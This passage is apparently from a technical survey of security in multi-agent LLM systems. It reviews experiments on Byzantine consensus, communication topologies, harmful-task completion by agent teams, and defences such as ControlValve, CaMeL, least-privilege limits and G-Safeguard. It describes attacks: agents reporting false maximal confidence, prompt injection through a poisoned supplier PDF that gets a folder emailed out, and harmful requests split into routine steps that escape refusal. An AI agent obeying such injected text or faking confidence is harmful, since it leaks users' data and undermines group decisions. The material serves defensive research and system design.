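### Six weak agents are not six hostile ones

All the "Byzantine" agents in these experiments were ordinary, less capable models. In the tests of the hidden-state probe, the honest agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B and the Byzantine ones on Llama 3 8B. In the tests of stated confidence, they again ran on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo respectively. Both kinds of agent had the same instructions to be a helpful assistant. No Byzantine agent lied about its confidence, coordinated with the others or told different neighbours different things. The "malicious agent attack strategies" listed in an appendix are choices about where in the graph to put the weaker models.

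The researchers also selected the questions, ten for each task, to separate the stronger model from the weaker one. The caption for the commonsense set describes them as questions that Llama 3.1 gets right and Llama 3 gets wrong. Llama 3.1 alone would therefore have scored 100%, which the group could at best match. The experiment tests whether the probe can identify the stronger model without being given that information.

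That makes the 85.7% share of faulty agents a poor measure of difficulty. The weaker agents were copies of one model running with a fixed random seed, so they probably gave similar answers with similar confidence. If so, each question is decided by a single comparison between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3. Adding more copies of Llama 3 hardly changes that comparison, because the rule gives an answer no extra weight for having more votes. The fifteen-agent test, with 93.3% of its agents faulty, is therefore not much harder than the seven-agent one.

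The commonsense results are also puzzling. The ten best probes for each model had at most a 72% chance of scoring a random right answer above a random wrong one. At that rate, Llama 3.1 would come out ahead on all ten questions only about 4% of the time (own arithmetic, treating the questions as independent), yet it did. The 72% refers to answers from the same model, so it may not apply when comparing two models with separately trained probes. But perhaps the probe for Llama 3.1 tends to give higher scores whatever the question, in which case the scores would reflect which model answered rather than whether the answer was right. Testing the system on questions that Llama 3 gets right and Llama 3.1 gets wrong would settle this.

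### What one false report can do

An attacker can exploit the same rule by reporting a confidence of 1.0. On a complete graph, every agent that reports a lower confidence then adopts the attacker's answer in a single round. On a sparser graph, only the attacker's neighbours do, but the answer can still win the second stage, as the honest agent's answer did on the star.

Lee and colleagues tested this in 2026. They distinguish faulty agents, which follow the protocol but make mistakes, from adversarial ones, which don't follow it. Their groups contained four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversarial agent that repeated answers from a weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. With GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-4o as the weak one, on a complete graph, average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. The group's answer was right on 5 of the 30 questions.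 One hostile agent among seven is well within what a classical protocol can handle, although Lee and colleagues also count the two weak agents as Byzantine.

Using more capable models doesn't solve the problem. In another test, Lee and colleagues gave problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, to a group of four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversarial agents. The four strong agents solved every problem on their own, but only 10% after applying CP-WBFT. The rule has an agent adopt a more confident neighbour's answer without checking it, so the agents don't use their ability to spot a wrong proof. When Lee and colleagues had each agent score its neighbours' answers for itself, the honest agents' majority was right on 93.3% of the same problems. Adversaries can then no longer sway other agents by reporting false confidence, but the method depends on the receiver's judgement,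 and an overconfident agent may reject answers that are better than its own.

Lee and colleagues tested only stated confidence, so the hidden-state probe might hold up better if the company runs all the models and reads their hidden states itself. An attacker who controls an agent then can't simply report a confidence of 1.0, as they could if each agent ran its own probe and sent the result. This setup requires access to the models' internals, which commercial providers generally don't offer.

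Even then, the probe measures whether an answer is likely to be right, and an injected agent may still answer correctly. In the supplier team, the reader might summarise the poisoned PDF accurately and include the attacker's request because the PDF contains it. That summary would correctly receive a high confidence score, which under CP-WBFT would help the request spread.

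## Choosing which agents may talk to each other

Under CP-WBFT, a single attacker can get every agent that receives its answer to adopt it. A designer can reduce how many agents receive the answer by choosing the communication graph before the run, whereas G-Safeguard cuts links during the run.

Early experiments favoured graphs with few links. Later work complicates that advice, because agents also use their links to correct mistakes and to find out what the whole task is.

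### False answers on five graphs

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) connected six GPT-4o-mini agents in five different network shapes. One agent, the attacker, argued for wrong answers. Every agent first answered a question alone. In each of nine further rounds, the agents read their neighbours' latest answers and reasons, then answered again. The table shows how often the five honest agents were right in the first and last rounds. The attacker's positions follow from the published graph measures (own check).

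| Shape | Attacker's position | True-or-false facts | Commonsense | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | At one end, 1 neighbour | 93.5 → 84.2% | 64.9 → 65.4% | 86.6 → 83.7% |
| Cycle | 2 neighbours | 93.9 → 78.2% | 63.9 → 61.4% | 87.1 → 83.9% |
| Binary tree | Root, 2 neighbours | 93.9 → 75.0% | 63.2 → 57.5% | 87.6 → 83.0% |
| Star | Hub, 5 neighbours | 95.0 → 66.8% | 64.1 → 53.5% | 86.7 → 84.8% |
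| Complete graph | 5 neighbours | 94.1 → 80.4% | 63.6 → 58.3% | 87.1 → 85.8% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that less connected graphs tend to be safer, and recommend shapes such as the chain and the cycle. The chain ranked first on facts and commonsense, but the complete graph, which has the most links, ranked second on facts and first on mathematics.

The experiment also put the attacker at the far end of the chain but at the hub of the star, so the results don't separate the effect of the shape from that of the attacker's position. A chain with the attacker in the middle might have done worse.

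Comparing the star with the complete graph is more informative, because the attacker could reach every honest agent directly in both. Unlike in a standard star, the outer agents also formed a ring, so each heard from the attacker and two honest agents. On the complete graph, each heard from the attacker and four honest agents, and final accuracy on facts was almost 14 points higher. Extra honest neighbours seem to help an agent that the attacker can reach directly.

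Distance from the attacker helps too. One agent was next to the attacker in the cycle and at the opposite end from it in the chain, and it was about ten points less accurate in the cycle. (The paper's discussion section states the reverse, that a smaller distance is safer, but this contradicts both its abstract and its measurements.)

The shape of the graph mattered much less when the agents could recognise the bad content. In a test with 103 stereotyped statements, the honest agents identified almost all of them as biased on every graph. In another test, with GPT-3.5-Turbo, five of the six agents on a complete graph produced harmful text, but the sixth still did not. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the safety training of the individual models. A sparse graph is therefore most useful against plausible falsehoods, which safety training does little to stop.

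### Which neighbours to believe

In NetSafe, agents read everything their neighbours sent. Lee and colleagues let each agent ignore some of its neighbours and work out which graphs can tolerate that. Their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, produced the 93.3% result on competition mathematics in the previous section.

Each agent answers the question, then has its own model score that answer from 0 to 1 by solving the problem again and comparing the results. The agent scores its neighbours' answers the same way. The designer sets F, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any reliable agent should have to cope with. Of the neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, the agent discards the lowest F, or all of them if there are fewer than F. Its model then reconsiders its answer in light of the remaining ones, and may keep it.

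Suppose F is 1 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. It discards the answer scored 0.3 and reads the other two. If the neighbours' answers had scored 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, it would have discarded none.

This rule can fail on a badly chosen graph. An agent with only one neighbour might discard that neighbour and receive no more messages. A cluster can also cut itself off if its members agree with one another and each discards its only outside contact.

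Lee and colleagues rule this out with a condition from earlier work on networks of simpler machines. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents that share no members, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group. The protocol requires r = F + 1, so that agent can discard F neighbours and still hear from at least one outside its group.

The two graphs below have six agents and nine links each. With F = 1, they need to be 2-robust.

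```
     Meets the condition          Fails the condition

             X                       A-------X
            / \                      |\     /|
           A---B                     | C---Z |
          / \ / \                    |/     \|
         Z---C---Y                   B-------Y
```

In the graph that fails, A, B and C form one group and X, Y and Z form the other. Each agent has exactly one neighbour in the opposite group. If A, B and C agree on a wrong answer, each may give its outside neighbour the lowest score and discard it. If X, Y and Z do the same, the groups stop hearing from each other, even though no agent is malicious.

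In the graph that meets the condition, the same split leaves every agent with two neighbours in the opposite group, so each still hears from at least one after discarding the other. The condition also holds for every other choice of two groups. Counting links per agent would have been misleading here, because every agent in the failing graph has three neighbours, while X, Y and Z in the other graph have only two.

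### What the proofs cover

Lee and colleagues prove two results for graphs that meet the condition, assuming that no reliable agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. First, a reliable agent always has at least one neighbour left after discarding, and every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer. Second, when every agent ignores up to F neighbours, at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

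The first result uses the agent's own scores, so it still holds when the agent's model finds a falsehood convincing and the agent keeps it. The second result is about links. An agent with poor judgement may discard honest neighbours, so the surviving route may pass through a Byzantine agent. Neither result establishes that the agents will agree or that their answers will be right, which is why the condition can allow three Byzantine agents among seven, one more than the classical one-third bound permits.

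A higher F also requires a much denser graph. Lee and colleagues set F to 3 in their experiments, and for seven agents the sparsest graph that qualifies has 18 of the 21 possible links (own arithmetic from their construction). The chains and cycles that Yu and colleagues recommend have far fewer links. The two recommendations differ because they make different assumptions about the agents. An agent that reads everything is safer with fewer sources, whereas one that discards its worst sources needs extra sources so that enough remain.

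### What the experiments add

Everything else known about the protocol comes from experiments. In a 2026 test, four agents running on GPT-4o-mini and two on GPT-3.5-turbo worked on 100 mathematics problems with one adversarial agent. Depending on the graph, the GPT-4o-mini agents scored 77–81% before they exchanged messages and 77–80% afterwards. When the agents used CP-WBFT instead, those scores fell to 41–50%.

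The protocol prevented most of the damage but did little to improve the stronger agents. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, agents running on a thinking version of Qwen3-4B lost 5 to 10 points. The majority of the honest agents was still right on 77% to 83% of the problems.

The results support the scoring rule, but they don't show whether the condition on the graph contributed anything, because every graph in these experiments met it. A test on a graph like the failing one above, with the same agents and the same attack, would help settle that.

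The attack was also mild. The adversarial agents repeated answers that a weak model had given to a different kind of question, and a capable model should easily score those as wrong. Lee and colleagues tested groups of seven and nine agents, with fixed graphs and no tools. With seven agents and six rounds, each question takes 91 calls to a language model, compared with seven if each agent answers once (own arithmetic).

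### When the user is the attacker

A group can also do harm when none of its agents is lying. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) tests what happens when a malicious user gives a group a harmful task. The agents have no special safety instructions, so the only protection is the underlying models' tendency to refuse.

The researchers adapted three existing single-agent benchmarks. They used 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, 44 on a computer desktop and 160 in programming, plus separate sets of harmless tasks. They compared 13 configurations: one agent working alone and 12 groups that differed in their roles, their topology or what the agents could see of one another's work. For each harmful task, they recorded whether the system refused at the planning stage, refused later, took some harmful action without finishing, or completed the task.

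The star, chain and mesh use the same four specialists, each with its own tools or role, but only the star has an orchestrator. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that each design completed using GPT-4o, with success on harmless tasks in brackets.

| Design | Browser | Programming | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% (92.9%) | 9.4% (58.0%) | 4.5% (2.0%) |
| Star | 31.0% (97.6%) | 17.5% (48.0%) | 9.1% (0%) |
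| Chain | 16.0% (95.2%) | 42.5% (56.0%) | 15.9% (0%) |
| Mesh | 7.0% (81.0%) | 20.6% (54.0%) | 13.6% (0%) |

The star was the most dangerous of the three groups in the browser and the least dangerous in the other two environments. The mesh completed the fewest harmful browser tasks but was also the worst at harmless ones. The desktop figures are the least reliable, because with 44 tasks the gap between 4.5% and 15.9% is only five tasks (own arithmetic). GPT-4o could do almost none of the harmless desktop tasks, so some of its low rates there may be due to inability.

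Language models judged the outcomes. After an initial round of corrections, the researchers checked a tenth of the remaining logs by hand and disagreed with 7% of the judgements. They fixed the errors they found, but small differences between designs still deserve little weight.

### Dividing up the work

How the group divided its tools mattered as much as its topology. In the browser, GPT-4o completed 3% to 5% of the harmful tasks when an orchestrator directed one executor that held all the tools, fewer than the 10% it completed alone. With the same tools split among two, three or four specialists, it completed 38%, 27% and 31%. The specialist groups also did slightly better than the single agent on harmless tasks, so a developer who tested only ordinary performance would have chosen the more dangerous design.

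In programming, even delegating to a single executor was harmful, raising the rate from 9.4% for one agent to between 14.4% and 25%. The rate was 25.6% with two specialists and 17.5% with four. Hagag and colleagues suggest that overlap in the specialists' tools may have helped, since several could run Python code, whereas each of the four browser specialists had its own type of action.

Across all three environments, groups running on GPT-4o did worse than one agent in 27 of 36 results (own count). Groups running on GPT-5.4 did worse in only 12 of 36.

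### How much the model matters

All six models took the browser tests. This table shows the share of harmful browser tasks they completed.

| Model | One agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

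Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 in the star cut the rate from 31% to 3%, a slightly larger drop than keeping GPT-4o and switching to the mesh. The mesh looked safest with GPT-4o, but it was level with the star for Llama and had the highest rate for Claude Sonnet 4, although the differences for Claude amount to a few tasks.

GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of the harmful programming tasks in any configuration, but between 6.8% and 15.9% of the harmful desktop tasks. It was also much better than GPT-4o at harmless desktop tasks, completing 42% when it worked alone, so it may have been more capable of finishing the tasks it didn't refuse.

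Low completion rates can also hide partial harm. When an orchestrator running on GPT-5.4 gave a complete browser plan to one executor, the group finished 3% of the harmful tasks but took at least one harmful action in another 25%.

### Does it matter who sees the goal?

Hagag and colleagues tentatively attribute the differences to how much of the goal each agent sees. In the star, a specialist receives only the orchestrator's current instruction and starts with an empty context each time. One of the browser tasks was to send a deceptive email in a vendor's name. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone, but in the star each specialist saw only a routine step, such as filling in a field, and the email was sent. In the mesh, the agents could see the goal and refuse on their own.

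In the programming chain, a design agent passes its plan to a coder, then to a reviewer and a tester. By the time a harmful request reaches the coder, it looks like an ordinary specification. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 84.4% with a single agent to 8.1% in the chain.

The specialists' narrow view is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't fit all the results. In the browser star, the orchestrator received the entire request whether it had a single executor or specialists below it. Yet the system refused 82% to 94% of the harmful tasks at the planning stage with a single executor, and only 40% to 45% with specialists. Asking a model to divide work among specialists may make it less likely to question the work, and Hagag and colleagues note that orchestrators split up tasks without assessing their safety.

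The programming mesh is another difficulty, because its agents refused only 33.1% of tasks at the planning stage and completed 20.6%, more than twice the single agent's rate. If they could also see the goal, they should have refused about as often as the single agent.

The researchers also varied how much earlier work the agents could see. In the most open setting, every agent could read all the others' actions and reasoning, which would normally reveal the goal. In the browser star with GPT-4o, the rate of harmful completion hardly changed, going from 31% to 33%. It rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the programming star and from 13.6% to 18.2% in the desktop mesh, but fell from 20.6% to 15% in the programming mesh. With Llama in the browser star, it rose from 35% to 45%. The extra information can help agents recognise harm or carry it out.

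In the browser, shared memory removed the mesh's main drawback. Success on harmless tasks rose from 81% to 97.6%, while harmful completion stayed about the same, at 8%. For GPT-4o on those browser tasks, the shared-memory mesh was a better design than either the star or the private mesh. The desktop result is a reason to test it before adopting it elsewhere.

### Isolation against context

Hagag and colleagues studied only malicious users, not injected documents, poisoned memories or hostile agents inside the group, so their experiments don't show how the same groups would handle the poisoned PDF in the supplier example. They also didn't add monitors that might have caught the harmful steps.

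Sharing information widely can make a group less safe when one of its agents is malicious. *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) gave harmful medical requests to groups of five GPT-4o agents, with one agent replaced by a malicious one. A language model scored the safety of the results. The malicious agent reduced the score by 8.7% to 9.6% when all the agents wrote to a shared pool, compared with 2.6% to 2.7% in a decentralised network.

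The evaluator judged the whole discussion in both of these designs. In a third design, which had a leader, it judged only the leader's verdict, so that design's losses are harder to compare with the others. The loss in the leader design grew from 3.6–6.0% after one round of debate to 17–19% after three, so longer contact with the malicious agent did more harm. In the shared pool, the loss shrank from about 13% with three agents to under 9% with six. As on the complete graph in NetSafe, having more honest agents seems to have diluted the malicious agent's influence.

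The supplier team faces both dangers. With few links, the reader's corrupted summary reaches fewer agents. But if the dispatcher hears only from the archivist, it can't learn that an instruction to send a folder came from a supplier's PDF. A link to the reader would let the dispatcher ask where the instruction came from, but it would also let the reader send the dispatcher that instruction directly.

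The company could avoid part of this dilemma by showing every agent the user's original request, to prepare a weekly supplier report, through a channel that no agent can write to. The dispatcher might then notice that sending out the contract folder isn't part of the task, and the agents would need no extra links. Hagag and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, since their settings showed agents either their own past reasoning or everyone's full history. In their browser star, GPT-4o completed as many harmful tasks when its specialists could read that full history as when they couldn't, which suggests that showing agents the original request might not be enough.

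## Limiting permitted actions: ControlValve and a six-agent test

DecentLLMs and CP-WBFT help a group choose an answer, but they don't control what an agent does with its tools. In the supplier team, one email from the dispatcher is enough to lose the contracts.

Having the agents vote on every tool call instead would take several more model calls each time, and the voters might rely on the same archivist's note that misled the dispatcher. Yang and colleagues treat group decisions and the use of delegated authority as separate interfaces, which attackers reach by different paths.

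Limits on authority follow the principle of least privilege, under which each component has only the powers its current job requires. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues for this principle by pointing out that an agent with no access to an external communication tool can't send documents out, whatever text an attacker gives it. The limit has to be enforced outside the model, because an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is only more text in the prompt, and an injection can override it.

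*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which least privilege can apply. The table uses examples constructed for the supplier team.

| Level | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| Tools | The reader has no email tool |
| Calls | The dispatcher can send email only after the writer finishes the report |
| Arguments | Email can go only to approved addresses |
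| Data | The archive removes contract prices before returning notes to the writer |
| Delegation | A helper that the writer calls in can read the notes and do nothing else |

### ControlValve's permitted paths

ControlValve mainly restricts which agents may call which others. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) present it as an alternative to alignment checks, in which a model judges whether each call to an agent is "related to" the user's objective and "likely to further" it. They found attacks that got past these checks even when advanced models did the checking.

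For each task, ControlValve generates a control-flow graph, a map of which agent calls may follow one another. Unlike a communication graph, it also fixes the order of calls for that task. ControlValve then attaches rules to each call, using a language model to write them without examples.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes two checks during the run. Ordinary code first checks that the graph contains the proposed call. If it does, a language model judges whether the call satisfies the attached rules. By the culprit test, the first check is a structural defence. The second depends on a judgement about a particular call, so it can make the same kinds of mistake as a detector. Even if the model wrongly approved every call it judged, the first check would still block calls outside the graph.

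A plan protects agents much less when nothing enforces it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) compared agents that wrote a plan first with agents that decided step by step, using four language models and 500 attacks per model for each type of agent. The attacks succeeded 79.05% of the time against the planners and 90.55% of the time against the step-by-step agents. The plan served only as guidance, and the planners usually departed from it when an attacker told them to.

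### A request with no valid edge

Suppose a user asks the supplier team to summarise a file. The permitted graph could be very short:

```
User ---> Orchestrator ---> Reader ---> Writer ---> User

          Dispatcher   (no edge leads here)
```

One rule might let the reader open only the file that the user named. Another might stop the writer from opening any files itself.

The file contains a sentence asking for the contract folder to be emailed to an outside address. The reader repeats it, and the writer tries to call the dispatcher. The graph has no edge from the writer to the dispatcher, so the code blocks the call, however plausible the request sounds. An alignment checker would have to decide whether emailing a folder that the file mentions could help with the summary, and a clever attacker can make that hard to judge.

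The graph doesn't protect the summary's content. If text in the file causes the writer to leave out an unfavourable clause, every call still follows the permitted path.

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, describes a similar case from a single-agent test. A user asked for a summary of a networking event and the other guests' email addresses. A model used the request and the list of available tools to write a plan containing only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description included an injected instruction to email an attacker, and the agent tried to obey it. The audit blocked the call because email was not in the plan. Shavit generated the plan three times, and each time the audit blocked the email and allowed the two legitimate lookups.

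### When the next step depends on the file

Now suppose the user says, "Read this supplier's letter and do whatever it requires." The letter might call for a reply, a payment, a meeting or nothing, and the planner can't determine which until an agent reads it.

The graph must include the dispatcher for the team to send the corrected invoice that an honest supplier asks for, but including it also lets a dishonest supplier ask for the contract folder. A rule that permits only what the letter requests is useless because the attacker wrote the letter. A rule that permits only invoices as attachments would stop the theft, but would also stop the team from sending honest suppliers copies of their own contracts.

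If the planner read the letter before drawing the graph, the attacker's text could influence the graph. A graph that starts out too permissive also stays that way for the whole task. The company would also need new graphs whenever agents joined or left the team.

Jha and colleagues argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in multi-agent systems, and that fragile definitions of "alignment" and the checkers' incomplete view of the run make the conflict worse. The letter illustrates the conflict, because a useful team has to act on outside content and an attacker can write some of that content. The file summary does not, since the team never needed to send an email. How much usefulness a company gives up therefore depends on how many of its tasks resemble the letter.

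### What a fixed plan costs

Shavit, of the security company Silverfort, measured this drawback for single agents. He replayed logs of GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) on 76 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and checked each tool call against a plan written by GPT-5.2. His attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attack compromised the original agent and the plan would not have stopped the first malicious call.

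| What the plan restricted | Attack success | Harmless tasks with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and their order | 8.1% | 28.5% |
| Tools and their arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, order and arguments | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The list of tools provided most of the protection. Also fixing the order of the tools, which is the closest match to ControlValve's graph, lowered attack success by another two percentage points but raised the share of harmless tasks flagged by 12 points. At least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. Some of those omissions may reflect poor planning rather than steps that nobody could have foreseen.

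A few exceptions recovered much of the lost usefulness. Shavit let the agent read the user's own mail, calendar and files freely, reasoning that an injected lookup does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. The system still had to control web page fetches because a web address can carry data out. With these exceptions, and with limits on tools and arguments only, the system blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks outright, and 4.3% of attacks reached a harmful step.

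An even simpler defence did nearly as well. In AgentDojo's own tests with the same GPT-4o model, another model chose the relevant tools before the agent started. This filter reduced attack success to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 67.1% without the filter. Most of the gain in safety therefore came without a measurable loss of usefulness. The conflict Jha and colleagues describe appears when a designer tries to remove the last few percentage points of attack success.

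Replaying logs may make these plans look both safer and less useful than they are. Shavit assumed that a blocked agent wouldn't try another route, but a hijacked agent might find one, and so might an agent that hasn't been hijacked but needs a different tool. None of the attacks targeted the plan. In a small live trial without any defence, GPT-5.2 ignored the injected instruction in all 20 runs, so the results apply mainly to older models that are easier to hijack.

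### How much should a checker see?

Shavit also tested GPT-5.2 as a checker that reviewed the calls the full plan had flagged and could release them. Shavit gave it the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not what the tools had returned, so that text in a poisoned document couldn't reach it directly.

The checker released 23 of 73 harmless calls and only 1 of 238 malicious ones. Its limited view did little harm to security, because it reviewed only calls that the plan had already stopped and tended to keep them blocked in unclear cases. The limited view did make the system less useful. For example, the checker had no information about where an email address had come from. About a third of harmless tasks still had a flag after its review.

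Jha and colleagues are right that missing context is a problem, but showing a checker everything exposes it to the attacker's text. If the checker saw the tool results, it could trace the address to a supplier's PDF, but it would also read whatever else the attacker had written there.

### CaMeL: separating control from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, handles this problem in a single agent by splitting the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a short Python program for the whole task. A quarantined model reads the documents but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a security policy.

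For the file summary, the program would open the file, pass its text to the quarantined model and return the result. A request in the file to send email could change the wording of the summary, but it couldn't add an email step to the program. In the letter task, the planning model could write separate branches for a reply, a payment and a meeting. The letter's contents would determine which branch ran, so an attacker could still choose among them.

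These guarantees don't automatically extend to a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2, and an injected instruction still led the group to send private data to an outsider. Each agent treated the agent that called it as its user, so outside data that one agent had handled as untrusted could reach the next as part of a trusted request. The sentence in the supplier's PDF became a task for the dispatcher in much the same way.

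The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. For example, the dispatcher's planning model might receive the instruction "send the attached report to the approved recipients", while the report travels separately as a value that the model can't see.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on five models, with 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tasks without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rates were 36.1%, 0.5% and 0%. Protecting each agent separately therefore prevented most of the successful attacks in this benchmark, but a few still got through. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defence, but this is little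 evidence of how it would handle stronger attacks.

Success on harmless tasks fell much more than in the test of the tool filter. On 112 harmless tasks from AssetOpsBench, which covers industrial equipment maintenance, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 points on average. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, these reductions averaged 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures on harmless tasks, both here and in the attack benchmark, occurred because the program was fixed before the agents had seen the data, the same problem as in the example of the supplier's letter.

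Multi-CaMeL also assumes a tree in which every agent has one parent. The supplier team's archive, which all seven agents can read, wouldn't fit that design without further work.

### Permitted actions that are dangerous together

A limit on each call can miss harm caused by a combination of calls. The company might reasonably let an agent read contracts and email suppliers, but not send one supplier's contract to another.

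Muruaga addresses this with a record of everything the agents have done in a session. Software checks each new action against the record and blocks it if it would complete a forbidden combination. When one agent delegates to another, the receiver inherits every prohibition and gets only the permissions that both the sender's scope and the receiver's role allow, so permissions can never grow along the chain.

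Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into each run after the first legitimate call, so that the test would not rely on a model's resistance to injection. Across AgentDojo's four domains, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. That result follows almost directly from forbidding the combination that the theft requires. The guarantee holds only if someone has listed every dangerous combination. Attacks that Muruaga classes as manipulation still succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 90.5%. Task success was 8.6 points lower in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

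### Four controls on six agents

In 2026, Rudrendu Kumar Paul and Nandy tested a combination of controls on one system that analysed financial documents. Its six agents were an orchestrator, a retriever, a coder, an analyst, a compliance checker and an output agent. They tried 50 versions of each of the 14 attack routes on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest attack success rate among the three models. An attack counted as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope.

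They added four controls:

- Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a provenance record, which lists its origin, the task that produced it and the agents that contributed to it.
- A sanitiser at each agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages and uses a classifier to look for instructions hidden in data.
- Each agent can use only the tools assigned to its role, and software outside the model enforces this.
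- An anomaly detector compares the traffic between agents with a graph of the expected message flows.

The table shows the success rate with each control alone and with all four. The last column averages the 14 routes (own arithmetic).

| Controls | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Between agents | Through the orchestrator | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
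| Signing and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report that overall success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The averaging method that reproduces the first figure gives 3.2% for the second, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong, but the reduction is large either way.

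Limiting tools by role had the smallest effect on the overall success rate, although it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. An agent can do harm without a forbidden tool, such as by approving something it should reject. The supplier team has the same weakness, because the dispatcher's job is to send email. But the success rate counts every violation equally, so it doesn't measure whether the remaining violations were less serious.

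The controls complemented one another. Sanitising worked best on content from outside, signing worked best on messages between agents, and no single control brought the overall success rate below 18%. But combining them added little protection against attacks through the orchestrator. Anomaly detection alone reduced the success rate of those attacks to 4.5%, and adding the other three controls lowered it only to 3.4%, a difference of about two attempts in 150 (own arithmetic). Paul and Nandy didn't test the full set with one control removed at a time, so their results don't show which control a company could do without.

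The researchers estimate that the controls add 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second run, and that the sanitiser's classifier has a false positive rate of 2.3%. They don't report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed. The results come from one research team, one test system and a fixed set of attacks, so they are a reason to try the combination elsewhere but can't be used to estimate how much protection another company would get.

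### What a signature proves

The reported effect of signing is hard to explain, because a valid signature identifies the sender but doesn't prove the sender is uncompromised. When the supplier team's reader passes on the poisoned summary, it signs the summary with its own key, so the archivist's check succeeds.

One of the four routes between agents works this way, with a compromised agent putting instructions in its own output. Paul and Nandy say signing prevents this because injected instructions can't forge a signature, but the compromised agent doesn't need to forge one. Another route, which they don't list among those that signing prevents, floods the receiver with long messages. It succeeded 28% of the time before they added any controls. If signing left this route unchanged and stopped the other three completely, the average success rate would be 7%, not the reported 2.8% (own arithmetic).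 The provenance record may have blocked more attacks than the description suggests, but the paper doesn't explain how.

A record of where the content came from would help the supplier team more than proof of who sent it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records the source of every value an agent passes to a tool. With this record, the company could forbid the dispatcher from using an address taken from a supplier's PDF, even if the request had valid signatures from the reader and the archivist.

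That rule works only if the record is preserved at each hand-over. Agents summarise and rephrase what they read, and Yang and colleagues note that rewritten information is harder to govern. If the archivist stored the request in its own words and the software recorded the archivist as the source, the request would again look to the dispatcher like an ordinary task from a colleague.

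## G-Safeguard: finding and cutting off compromised agents

Permission limits and signatures restrict what an agent can do, but they don't identify which of the company's agents are compromised. After each round, G-Safeguard uses the agents' messages to estimate how likely each agent is to be compromised, then blocks the suspected agents from sending anything in the next round. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this detect-then-isolate pattern, and *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reuses it in a detector that trains without labelled attacks.

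### The utterance graph

G-Safeguard combines the communication graph with the agents' messages to form what Wang and colleagues call a multi-agent utterance graph. Each agent is a node and each link is an edge. Both carry a vector, a list of numbers that represents text. A small embedding model produces the vectors, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

An agent's node vector represents everything it has written so far. The edge vector from agent j to agent i represents all the messages j has sent to i. Because the number of messages varies, a learned function merges their vectors into one of fixed length. This function ignores the order of the messages, so the edge vector is the same whether the hostile messages came before or after the honest ones.

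### From vectors to a probability

A graph neural network is a model that updates each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. In G-Safeguard, the update for agent i is

new hᵢ = COMB(hᵢ, AGGR{ψ(hⱼ, eⱼᵢ)}),

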